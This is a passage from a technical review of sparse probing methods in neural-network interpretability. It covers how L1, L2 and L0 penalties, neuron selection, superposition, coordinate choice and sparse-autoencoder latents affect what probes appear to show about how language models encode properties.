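Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) examined this problem in brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A region that only cancels noise is worth including in a model if the goal is accurate prediction, but it would mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove tissue.

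The table shows how penalties change the weights in the two-neuron case. The last column gives the variance explained after multiplying the probe's scores by the best constant, which removes the effect of shrinkage.

| Penalty | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 80% |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | 0.084 | −0.008 | 55% |
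| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 98% |
| Lasso, λ = 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 50% |

A strong penalty of either kind shrinks or removes the weight on the unrelated neuron, but it also lowers accuracy a lot. Anyone who chose λ by validation accuracy would therefore keep that neuron. Sparsity doesn't guarantee that the selected neurons carry the property.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues correct the weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the activations, which gives each neuron's covariance with the probe's score, up to a constant factor. For the unpenalised probe, this turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which correctly gives the second neuron zero weight. The correction is incomplete for penalised weights. The ridge probe with λ = 1 gives (0.6, 0.2) and the lasso probe with λ = 0.4 gives (0.6, 0.3), because their scores still contain some of $n$. Using each neuron's covariance with the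 labels instead avoids the problem. For a yes-or-no property, this amounts to using the difference between class means.

### Local and distributed codes in the brain

Brain-imaging researchers use the same penalties to find which parts of the brain carry information. Their inputs are voxels, small volumes of tissue whose activity a scanner measures. *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks* (Cox and Rogers, 2021) shows that the penalty can determine whether a code looks local or distributed, even when accuracy hardly changes.

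One study trained a small artificial network ten times, added noise to its activations, and tested whether probes could identify the units that carried information about two categories. Ridge (L2) reached 59.2 per cent accuracy and the lasso (L1) 57.2 per cent, with no significant difference between them. Ridge gave every unit some weight, and the informative units were no more likely than chance to be among those with the largest weights. The lasso reliably selected only three units, all of them informative, and missed most of the other informative units.

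Cox and Rogers' alternative, the sparse-overlapping-sets (SOS) lasso, fits all participants at once. It groups nearby voxels into overlapping sets $S$ and uses the penalty

$$\sum_S\Bigl[(1-\gamma)\sum_{i\in S}|w_i|+\gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}w_i^2}\Bigr],$$

where γ sets the balance between the two terms. The square root makes it cheaper to put several nonzero weights in one set than to scatter them over many. In the simulation, this method reached 68.3 per cent accuracy and found almost all the units that jointly encoded the categories.

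They then used both methods to tell faces from everything else in brain scans of ten people looking at 90 pictures of celebrities, places and objects. The lasso was 88.6 per cent accurate and the SOS lasso 86.8 per cent, again not a significant difference. But the voxels the lasso selected clustered in regions at the back and underside of the brain that researchers already associated with faces and places, while those the SOS lasso selected spanned all four lobes.

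Cox and Rogers couldn't tell from accuracy which picture was right, so they refitted the probes using only voxels in the frontal and parietal lobes, where the lasso had selected few. The lasso still reached 82.2 per cent accuracy. It had left most of those voxels out because others made them unnecessary, even though they carried a strong signal. When the task was to recognise places, the SOS lasso found a compact set of regions, so it doesn't make every code look distributed. Researchers can run the same refitting check on neurons by removing those a sparse probe selected and fitting a new probe to the rest.

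*Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space* (2024) openly presents the assumption behind its penalty as a hypothesis that brain signals are redundant and sparse, with only a small share of measurements carrying the information. Simulations can make such an assumption look good even when it is wrong. *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology* (2024) warns that highly sparse models might excel when a simulated deficit comes from one or two regions but do poorly on real data.

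### Stability of the selected neurons

A list of neurons is more convincing if different data would produce much the same list. The lasso's list is less stable when neurons are correlated. In the earlier example where neuron B was an imperfect copy of neuron A, the lasso would add B first by chance in about 2 per cent of samples of 100 examples. If the correlation between the neurons were 0.99 instead of 0.95, this would happen in about 18 per cent of samples. The list would then contain a different neuron, although the probe's accuracy would barely change.

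Rankings by difference in means don't have this weakness, because each neuron is scored separately. Antverg and Belinkov found that the rankings from Probeless, which uses this method, were the most consistent across languages. For grammatical number, the top 100 neurons for Spanish and French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance.

Researchers can refit a penalised probe many times and count how often each neuron gets a nonzero weight. Cox and Rogers did something similar across their ten networks, and accepted a unit only if the lasso selected it more often than with shuffled labels. Stability across fits can also guide the choice of penalty strength. *Sparsity Is Better with Stability* (2017) compares choosing it by accuracy alone with choosing it by both accuracy and the overlap or correlation between weight maps from different fits.

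Counting how often the lasso selects each neuron across refits can mislead when neurons are near copies of each other. If four almost identical neurons carry a property and the lasso picks one of them in each refit, each may be selected in only about a quarter of the refits. A rule that keeps neurons selected at least half the time would then discard all four, even though every refit used one of them. Counting how often the lasso selects any member of a correlated group avoids this problem.

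## L0 constraints and how many neurons a feature seems to need

An L0 constraint limits a probe to at most $k$ neurons. By fitting probes with different values of $k$, researchers can see how many neurons they need to predict a property well. That number depends partly on how they chose the neurons, which examples they used, and how many near copies of the signal the layer contains. A probe that predicts French well from one neuron, or "social security" from three, therefore doesn't by itself show that the network encodes the property in only that many neurons.

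### Choosing the neurons

Gurnee and colleagues built each $k$-sparse probe by selecting $k$ neurons and then fitting a logistic probe to those neurons alone, so shrinkage during selection didn't carry over to the final weights.

The fastest way to select neurons is to rank them by the difference between their mean activations in the two classes, as Probeless does, and take the top $k$. Adaptive thresholding, which is slower, fits an elastic-net probe to many neurons, keeps the $k$ with the largest absolute weights, refits the probe to them, and repeats this with progressively smaller $k$. One run therefore gives a probe for each $k$ used.

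Ranking neurons individually and adaptive thresholding can both miss the best set. In Zhao and Yu's three-neuron example, individual ranking misses the best pair. Adaptive thresholding with a weak penalty finds that pair, because the third neuron has almost no weight in the full fit. But at $k=1$, adaptive thresholding can only choose between the two neurons it has kept, so it misses the third, which is the best single predictor.

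Gurnee and colleagues compared several selection methods across their models and features. The table gives F1 scores on new data, taken at the best layer for each combination of model and feature and then averaged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe finds).

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
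|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

The L1 ranking, which reflects what each neuron adds to the others, is worse than the difference in means at $k=1$ and better at $k=8$. The exact search isn't the best method even at $k=1$, because it minimises a penalised loss on the training data rather than maximising F1 on new data. It also covered only the 50 neurons with the largest differences in means, and stopped after a minute even if it hadn't finished.

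Excluding random selection, the choice of method changes these averages by less than two points. The random neurons do surprisingly well, but Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences in means before fitting any probes. If the random neurons came from that pool, they were better than typical neurons.

### Exact search with cutting planes

The exact search uses an algorithm from Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*. Write $c(S)$ for the lowest penalised loss of any probe that uses only the neurons in a set $S$, with the loss summed over examples and an L2 penalty of strength λ. Once the algorithm has fitted a probe to $S$, it can calculate a lower bound for any other set $S'$ without fitting a probe to it:

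$$c(S')\ge c(S)+\lambda\sum_{j\in S\setminus S'}w_j^2-\frac{1}{4\lambda}\sum_{j\in S'\setminus S}r_j^2.$$

The first sum covers the neurons that $S'$ leaves out, whose fitted weights are $w_j$, and the second covers the neurons that $S'$ adds. We define $r_j=\sum_i g_ih_{ij}$, where $h_{ij}$ is neuron $j$'s activation on example $i$ and $g_i$ is the slope of the loss at that example's score. A neuron has a large $r_j$ if its activations track the current probe's errors, so adding it might help.

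Each fitted set provides one such bound, called a cut. At each step, the solver finds the set with the lowest loss that the cuts so far allow, fits a probe to it and adds a new cut. The best fitted set is optimal once the cuts rule out a lower loss for every other set.

The bounds are only useful if the L2 penalty is fairly strong, because the last term grows without limit as λ approaches zero. With squared error, the bound on the possible gain from adding one standardised neuron to an empty set is too high by a factor of $1+n/\lambda$. For 1,000 examples and λ = 10, that factor is 101, and the solver can rule out very few sets. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) notes that exact solvers need relatively large L2 penalties and are orders of magnitude slower than approximate methods. Gurnee and colleagues often had to use a high L2 penalty to speed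 up the search.

The strong penalty can change which set is optimal. Suppose the strongest neuron in the earlier four-neuron example, with a weight of 0.8, has an exact copy. For $k=2$, the best unpenalised pair is this neuron and the one with a weight of 0.4, which explain 80 per cent of the variance. But if λ/n is above 0.67, the optimal pair is the neuron and its copy, because splitting the weight between copies lowers the L2 penalty. This pair explains only 64 per cent of the variance, so a proof that a set is optimal for the penalised loss does not show that it explains the most variance.

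In simulations with 1,000 inputs, 30 of them relevant, Bertsimas and colleagues chose $k$ by accuracy on validation data. As the number of examples grew, the number of inputs selected by the exact method approached 30, while the lasso kept many irrelevant ones. The team also classified lung tumours from the activity of 14,858 genes. The exact logistic classifier used 50 genes and had a ROC-AUC of 0.982, while the lasso used 171 and had a ROC-AUC of 0.987. With the loss of a support vector machine, the exact method used 30 genes and had a ROC-AUC of 0.975. The number of inputs that a property seems to need can therefore vary with the loss as well as the penalty.

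### Gates that gradient descent can learn

Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of nonzero weights directly, because a small change in a nonzero weight leaves the count unchanged. One solution multiplies each neuron by a random gate between 0 and 1 and learns how likely the gate is to be open. A common version draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Bigl(\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\theta\Bigr)\right),\qquad z=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\,1.2s-0.1)\bigr),$$

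where σ is the logistic function, $z$ is the gate, θ is learned and τ is fixed. Stretching $s$ beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then cutting it off allows the gate to be exactly 0 or exactly 1. The gate is open, meaning nonzero, with probability $\sigma(\theta+2.4\tau)$. At τ = 2/3, this probability is 0.83 when θ is 0 and 0.03 when θ is −5.

Adding these probabilities over all neurons gives the expected number of open gates. This number changes smoothly with θ, so it can serve as an L0 penalty. Unlike an L1 penalty, it doesn't shrink the weights of the neurons it keeps, because it doesn't depend on the size of those weights. After training, researchers fix each gate at 0 or 1.

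In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), De Cao, Schmid and colleagues used gates to choose which neurons to change in a recurrent language model with 1,300 neurons. Where a gate was open, they replaced the neuron's activation with a learned value. They trained the gates and values to make the model prefer the wrong verb form, such as "admires" after a plural subject. Changing five neurons at the subject reversed the model's preference in 88.8 per cent of sentences. When they made the change at every word, an average of 3.3 neurons reversed it in 99.3 per cent.

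These counts are causal, unlike a probe's $k$, but they don't show that only five neurons normally encode the subject's grammatical number. Most of the values learned for the subject had magnitudes between 0.8 and 1, and a neuron in this kind of network can't exceed 1. Pushing five neurons close to their limits may have the same effect as making smaller changes to many more.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, placed the gates on the weights inside BERT. They trained the gates together with a small classifier on top, so the probe searches for a part of BERT that can do the task. To give the search time, they kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training and raised it steadily over the next half. In recognising names, the subnetwork probe scored 87.9 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 84.8. On a copy of BERT with random weights, the scores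 were 30.8 and 53.3, so the subnetwork probe was less able to learn this task by itself. For parts of speech, the subnetwork probe scored slightly higher than the other probe on both the trained and the random weights, so it didn't have that advantage.

Closing gates inside BERT changes the activations of later layers, so the number of open gates doesn't measure how many neurons carry a property in the original network. The location of the open gates does give a rough idea of where the relevant computation takes place. Cao and colleagues found that the weights kept for parts of speech were in lower layers than those for grammatical dependencies, and those for names were higher still. With a random encoder, the kept weights were spread evenly over the layers.

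### Over 100 features in seven models

Gurnee and colleagues used $k$-sparse probes to look for over 100 features in the seven Pythia models. The features included parts of speech, programming languages, LaTeX markup, compound words and facts about people. They probed neurons inside each layer's feed-forward (MLP) block, where there is more reason to expect features to line up with single neurons than in the layer's output. They reduced $k$ from 256 to 1 using adaptive thresholding and recorded the best F1 across layers at each step.

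On average, probes needed fewer neurons to reach a given F1 in larger models, but this varied by feature. The representations of programming languages and facts about people were concentrated in fewer neurons in larger models, while those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some of the simplest features of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons why the number of neurons a feature seems to need can change with model size. Larger models can learn rarer features, so a neuron for a particular fact may appear only above a certain size. Larger models can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger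 model, even though each neuron is more specific.

For a few properties, no small set of neurons was enough. Probes for false statements in CounterFact kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,024, where accuracy was 90 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues usually kept that many neurons before fitting, so the improvement may have stopped only because the probe had no more neurons to use.

French, at the other extreme, seems to need only one neuron. When the researchers recorded activations token by token, they found single neurons that were active on nearly all French text and rarely on anything else, apart from French names and similar words in other languages. Fixing such a neuron at zero harmed the smallest model's predictions of French text far more than the largest model's. The smallest model has 12,288 MLP neurons and the largest has 524,288, so the largest may have many other neurons with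 the same function, or it may make little use of the one that was fixed. A good probe with $k=1$ is consistent with either explanation.

For 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", the negative examples contained one of the two words without the other, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a single word. Many individual neurons separated the compound words from these negative examples almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" from nearly all the other word combinations in the data.

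Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example in a real language model of superposition among neurons, where features share neurons because there are more features than neurons. Sharing works well for word pairs because only one pair can end at any given token. If each of three neurons responds to 1 in 100 other pairs, independently of the other two, only one in a million of those pairs activates all three. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if a linear probe must be able to read every feature, provided few features are active at once.

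The number of neurons that seem to represent a feature in superposition also depends on how success is measured. For compound words, F1 was high with very few neurons, but the logistic loss kept falling as Gurnee and colleagues added more, then levelled off at a fairly clear point. They suggest that this point might indicate how many neurons the model uses. Using more neurons than classification requires can help a network, because a wider gap between "social security" and everything else passes less noise to later layers.

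### From an accuracy curve to a claim about coding

If one neuron predicts a property poorly and several predict it well, superposition is only one possible explanation. The property may be a union of narrower features. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for the names of athletes in different sports, so a probe for athletes in general needs one neuron per sport. The property may instead be a combination of broader features. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons for a person's sex and for whether the person is alive, and a probe for living female footballers could combine these with a football neuron.

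The three kinds of coding can produce similar curves. In the table, the union is three equally common sports, each with its own neuron. The combination is three independent properties, each true of half the people, and a person must have all three to be a positive example. In the superposition case, an eighth of the examples are positive, and each of three neurons is active on all of those and on a fifth of the rest, chosen independently for each neuron.

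| Coding | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 2 | F1 at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Combination | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Superposition | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Precision and recall are more informative than F1 here. A single neuron from the union has perfect precision but a recall of only one third. A single neuron from either of the other two codes is active on every positive example but also on many negative ones. Researchers can also check which neurons are active together, since each athlete activates one neuron in the union, while every positive example activates all three neurons in the other two codes.

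Neither check separates a combination from superposition, so researchers have to look at what else activates each neuron. If a neuron responds to living people in general, the probe has probably found a combination. If it responds to dozens of unrelated phrases, that suggests superposition. This takes judgement, and first impressions can be wrong. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations for every token in the vocabulary, they found that the athlete neurons responded to anything related to their sport, except the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

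Accuracy can also rise with $k$ for reasons other than the presence of several features. The second neuron may only cancel noise in the first, as in the earlier French example, or several neurons may be noisy copies of one signal. If the two classes are equally common and their means lie one standard deviation either side of the threshold, one neuron classifies 84 per cent of examples correctly. Averaging four such neurons with independent noise raises this to 98 per cent.

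### One accurate neuron

A high score at $k=1$ shows that a neuron separates the positive examples from the negative ones in the dataset, but the neuron may also respond to other things. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings accounted for the rest.

The probe's score did not show this because the dataset contained far more titles than ordinary text does. If one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, and a neuron is active on all of these and on one in 1,000 of the others, half of its activations are on tokens outside titles. But in a dataset with one title token for every four others, its precision would be 99.6 per cent.

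In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeated the word-pair test on a much larger scale, with 1,500 pairs and newer models. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, probes with one neuron had an average ROC-AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and probes with eight neurons reached 0.98 to 0.99. For each pair, they then took the best single neuron and found the passage that activated it most in a large collection of web text. None of the 1,500 passages contained the relevant pair. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has many more neurons divided among specialised subnetworks, about 20 per cent of the passages did.

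This supports the earlier finding that neurons for word pairs respond to many other things, and shows that a good score at $k=1$ proves little. The neurons may still respond to the pair, since a neuron can respond strongly to "social security" and even more strongly to something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that sparse probes can score well even when the chosen neuron doesn't represent the concept.

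They also confirmed that a few neurons are often enough for a good probe. On 113 tasks, ranging from sentiment to programming languages, the best single neurons in eight models had an average ROC-AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, and sets of 16 reached 0.89 to 0.93. They chose the best layer for each task using the test data, which makes these figures slightly too high. Searching so many neurons also makes it easier to find a good one by chance.

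### Copies that a sparse probe leaves out

Once a sparse probe includes a neuron, a copy of that neuron adds nothing, so the probe leaves it out. A probe with $k=1$ can therefore be perfectly accurate whether one neuron carries the property or a hundred do. A curve of accuracy against $k$ measures how few neurons are enough to predict the property, not how many carry it.

De Cao and colleagues got the same effect with gates in a search based on interventions. They ran the search 25 times on one model, changing the chosen neurons at every word. Three neurons appeared in every run, but three others appeared in 56, 44 and 32 per cent of runs. A single run could easily have missed the neuron chosen in 44 per cent of runs, even though it was one of two that earlier researchers had linked to the number of the subject by switching off neurons individually.

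Researchers can find copies as Cox and Rogers did with voxels, by removing the selected neurons, refitting the probe on the rest, and repeating. If the best neuron scores 0.95 and the best of the rest scores 0.94, at least two neurons carry the property. If the second score is 0.60, no other single neuron comes close, but a group of them still might, so it is worth also refitting with a larger $k$ or fitting a ridge probe to all the remaining neurons.

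In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested what happens without this check, using small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed a probe's direction from the activations, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases, so the removal had left the information intact. If a representation stores a label twice, a new probe can read the remaining copy.

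Deleting a single direction had made some of the representations look unimportant. Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. Deleting all of these directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent.

The same procedure is harder to finish with neurons, because so many of them carry a little information. Even a probe on eight random neurons reached an F1 of 0.755 in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, so researchers might have to remove most of a layer before accuracy fell to chance. How quickly accuracy falls is more informative than the total number of neurons removed. If researchers also remove the neurons from the running network, they need to compare the damage with the effect of removing the same number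 of random neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested for copies by intervening on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. They looked for the neurons that make the model choose "are" over "is" after a plural subject, and selected about 200 by estimating each neuron's effect on the output. Fixing all the other neurons at their average activations left the model's preference almost unchanged. Fixing only the 200 at their averages almost eliminated it, so the remaining neurons did not contain a copy that could produce the preference on its own.

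This number can't be compared directly with a probe's $k$, because it covers every step from reading the subject to choosing the verb, over all layers, and counts a neuron twice if it matters at two positions in the sentence. A probe might need only one of those 200 neurons to tell whether the subject is plural.

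## Why sparse probes depend on the coordinate system

Probe results under L0 and L1 penalties depend on which directions in activation space are the neuron axes, because rotating the axes can change the number of nonzero weights and the sum of their absolute values. The L2 penalty doesn't depend on the axes, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. A rotation also preserves the information in the activations. If a rotation $R$ turns every representation $h$ into $Rh$, a probe with weights $Rw$ gives the same scores as the original probe $w$ gave on $h$, because $(Rw)\cdot(Rh)=w\cdot h$.

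Rotating the coordinate system can greatly change a probe's L0 and L1 penalties. A direction of length 1 that lies along a single neuron has an L0 norm (number of nonzero weights) of 1 and an L1 norm (sum of absolute weights) of 1. If a rotation spreads it evenly over 4,096 neurons, each weight has magnitude 1/64, so the L0 norm rises to 4,096 and the L1 norm to 64.

Suppose the neurons are uncorrelated with variance 1, and a single neuron with a weight of 0.8 explains 64 per cent of a property's variance. A rotation then spreads the property evenly across all the neurons, so that every unpenalised weight is 0.0125. A ridge probe with λ = 1 explains 48 per cent of the variance both before and after the rotation. A lasso probe with λ = 0.35 gives the original neuron a weight of 0.45 before the rotation, but sets every weight to zero afterwards. A probe limited to one neuron explains 64 per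 cent of the variance before the rotation and 0.016 per cent afterwards. Someone who used only sparse probes could conclude that the rotated representation lacks the property.

Standardising each neuron also breaks L2's rotation invariance. In the earlier example of a loud and a quiet neuron, the ridge probe on standardised activations pointed 88 degrees away from the loud neuron. If we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees, the two coordinates have equal variance, so standardising no longer amplifies the quiet direction, and the probe points only 4 degrees away from the loud neuron's original direction.

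### How many examples each penalty needs

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) showed that this difference affects how much data a probe needs. If a few inputs are enough for good predictions, the number of examples that L1 logistic regression needs grows only with the logarithm of the total number of inputs. Going from 1,000 inputs to 4,096 raises the logarithm by about 20 per cent.

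Ng proved that any rotation-invariant method, including L2 logistic regression, needs a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs on some problems, even when the label depends only on whether a single input exceeds a threshold. Such a method does equally well however the problem is rotated, so it has to be able to find a boundary in any direction. L1 has an advantage when that direction is one of the axes.

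In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input, L1's error stayed very low even with 1,000 inputs, while L2's quickly approached 50 per cent as the number of inputs grew. L1 also did better when three inputs were relevant, and when every input was relevant but each was half as relevant as the one before.

The result for rotation-invariant methods is a worst case, and Ng's simulated inputs had no structure that L2 could exploit. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If a property lies along a high-variance direction, a probe with an L2 penalty can find it with few examples. L1's advantage also disappears if a rotation spreads the relevant direction over all the input coordinates.

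Researchers can test whether the axes matter for a property by fitting one lasso probe to the activations and another to a randomly rotated copy, tuning λ for each. If the probe on the original activations needs far fewer training examples, the property is probably concentrated on a few neurons. If the two probes do equally well, the selected neurons have no special status.

### Neurons and the residual stream

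A transformer's MLP blocks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so their computation depends on the axes. Rotating the activations first would change the result. For example, a function that replaces negative values with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

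Giving each feature its own MLP neuron is therefore useful, because the nonlinearity can then switch each feature on or off independently. Gurnee and colleagues' French neurons are consistent with this. But the nonlinearity doesn't guarantee one feature per neuron, since some neurons are shared by many word pairs.

Each layer reads the running total of earlier outputs, called the residual stream, through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. If we rotated the stream and adjusted all these matrices to match, the network would compute the same function, apart from complications due to normalisation. The design therefore gives no reason to prefer the coordinate axes over other directions, so a sparse probe that selects a few residual coordinates needs more justification than one that selects a few MLP neurons.

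Training can still make some axes special, for instance because Adam scales the step for each weight separately. The clearest evidence is that a few residual coordinates have enormous values. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. They attribute this to massive activations, which early MLP blocks write into a few coordinates at certain tokens.

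In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token accounted for most of this variance. Leaving it out lowered the component's share from 97 to 3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7 per cent without the first token.

The coordinates with massive activations show that the axes of the residual stream aren't interchangeable, but they don't show that labelled properties lie along those axes. Massive activations can be mostly independent of the input, and their apparent function is to attract attention to particular tokens. Their scale can also distort a lasso probe trained on unstandardised activations.

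An L1 probe on the residual stream can still be useful for prediction. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) fitted lasso probes to the residual stream of a robot-control model to predict how its embedding of a scene would change. They based their conclusions on the probes' predictive accuracy rather than on which coordinates the probes selected. If the axes were arbitrary, the L1 penalty might have made the probes less accurate, but it wouldn't have led the paper to misidentify which coordinates were important.

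### SAE latents as learned coordinates

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the neuron axes with directions learned from the activations. Its encoder computes the latents $z$, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the representation:

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad h\approx b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_jd_j.$$

Here $f$ is a nonlinear function and $d_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ adds when it is active. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping $z$ sparse, either with an L1 penalty on the latents or by limiting how many can be active.

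Sparsity in an SAE differs from sparsity in a probe. An SAE with an L0 of 64 has 64 active latents on a typical input, and different inputs activate different ones. A probe with $k=1$ uses the same latent for every input.

If we rotated the activations and trained the SAE again, its directions would rotate with them, apart from optimiser effects. Sparse probes on latents therefore don't depend on the neuron axes, but they do depend on the SAE's size, sparsity, training data and random seed. A successful probe shows that a few latents of one particular SAE are enough to predict a property.

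The number of latents a property seems to need depends partly on how the SAE was trained. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called feature absorption. Suppose one latent detects words that begin with S, and another detects a particular word that begins with S. Activating both on that word is redundant, so training for sparsity tends to keep the first latent inactive there. The first latent might then detect 95 per cent of words that begin with S and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent. A probe would need extra latents to find the missed words, even if the network represents the first letter along a single direction.

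A property can also be decodable without having its own latent. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the full representation predicted errors in reconstructing a particle's direction with a ROC-AUC of 0.925, but that no single latent passed the validation tests for that task.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

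### SAE probes against probes on raw activations

Ng's result suggests that sparse probes on SAE latents would do especially well with few examples if the latents were good coordinates for the properties researchers care about. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on topics from grammar to news headlines. Most of their experiments used the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text.

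The SAE probes used L1 logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose means differed most between classes. The SAEs had between about 16,000 and a million latents. The baselines used raw activations and included L2 logistic regression, unpenalised regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each method was tuned over ten hyperparameter settings.

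Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of baseline methods improved performance. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score, once from the baselines alone and once with SAE probes included, and compared the test scores. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also brought no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5 per cent of the data.

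Plain logistic regression also did better on average when some training labels were wrong, and usually when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent had learned something narrower than the concept of a living room. It identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but its ROC-AUC fell to 0.64 on French sentences, and it was inactive on the French translation of the phrase.

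A sparse probe did have an advantage on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models relabel 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label on a quarter of them. On the sentences that seemed mislabelled, a probe with one latent matched the new labels more often than a probe with 128 latents, and logistic regression on raw activations matched them least often. A probe with one latent has little capacity to fit labelling mistakes, so this advantage may come from the limit on $k$ as much as from the SAE.

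Some earlier studies found that SAE probes did better, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to weak baselines. One study took each latent's highest value across the tokens of a text, and did the same with each coordinate of the raw activations. A latent's highest value shows whether it was strongly active anywhere in the text, but the highest value of an arbitrary residual coordinate has no such meaning, and a rotation would change the result.

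When Kantamneni and colleagues combined latents in this way, SAE probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6 per cent of datasets, compared with 2.2 per cent when the SAE probes also used only the last token. They then added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token. It uses the activations only through dot products with two learned vectors, so it doesn't depend on the axes. With this baseline added, SAE probes won on 8.7 per cent of datasets.

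Google DeepMind reported negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks in 2025, and announced in the report's title that the team was giving SAE research lower priority. According to Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the report echoed Kantamneni and colleagues' findings on a safety-relevant probing task. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

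Work from 2026 mostly supports the negative result. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, probes on SAE latents and on raw activations both scored 92.21 per cent across eight text datasets. A slower method that optimises the sparse code separately for each example scored 92.38 per cent, so better codes may help slightly. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* argues that positive and negative findings needn't contradict each other, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, which latents they select, and which classifiers and baselines they use.

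Artificial data can show whether the problem is sparse coordinates in general or current SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the activations are sums of known sparse features. Logistic probes on the raw activations detected these features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. An SAE that had learned the true features perfectly would score 1, so the SAEs fell short here because they learned the features imperfectly.

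### Separating the coordinates from the penalty

Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coordinates. Their SAE probes used preselected latents and an L1 penalty, while their logistic baseline used all the raw coordinates and an L2 penalty, and they didn't include an L1 probe on raw activations. This doesn't matter for choosing the most accurate probe, but it leaves open why the SAE probes did worse.

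The limit on the number of latents was probably part of the reason, since accuracy rose with $k$ on almost all the datasets. The choice between L1 and L2 probably mattered less, because the researchers had already cut the inputs to at most 128.

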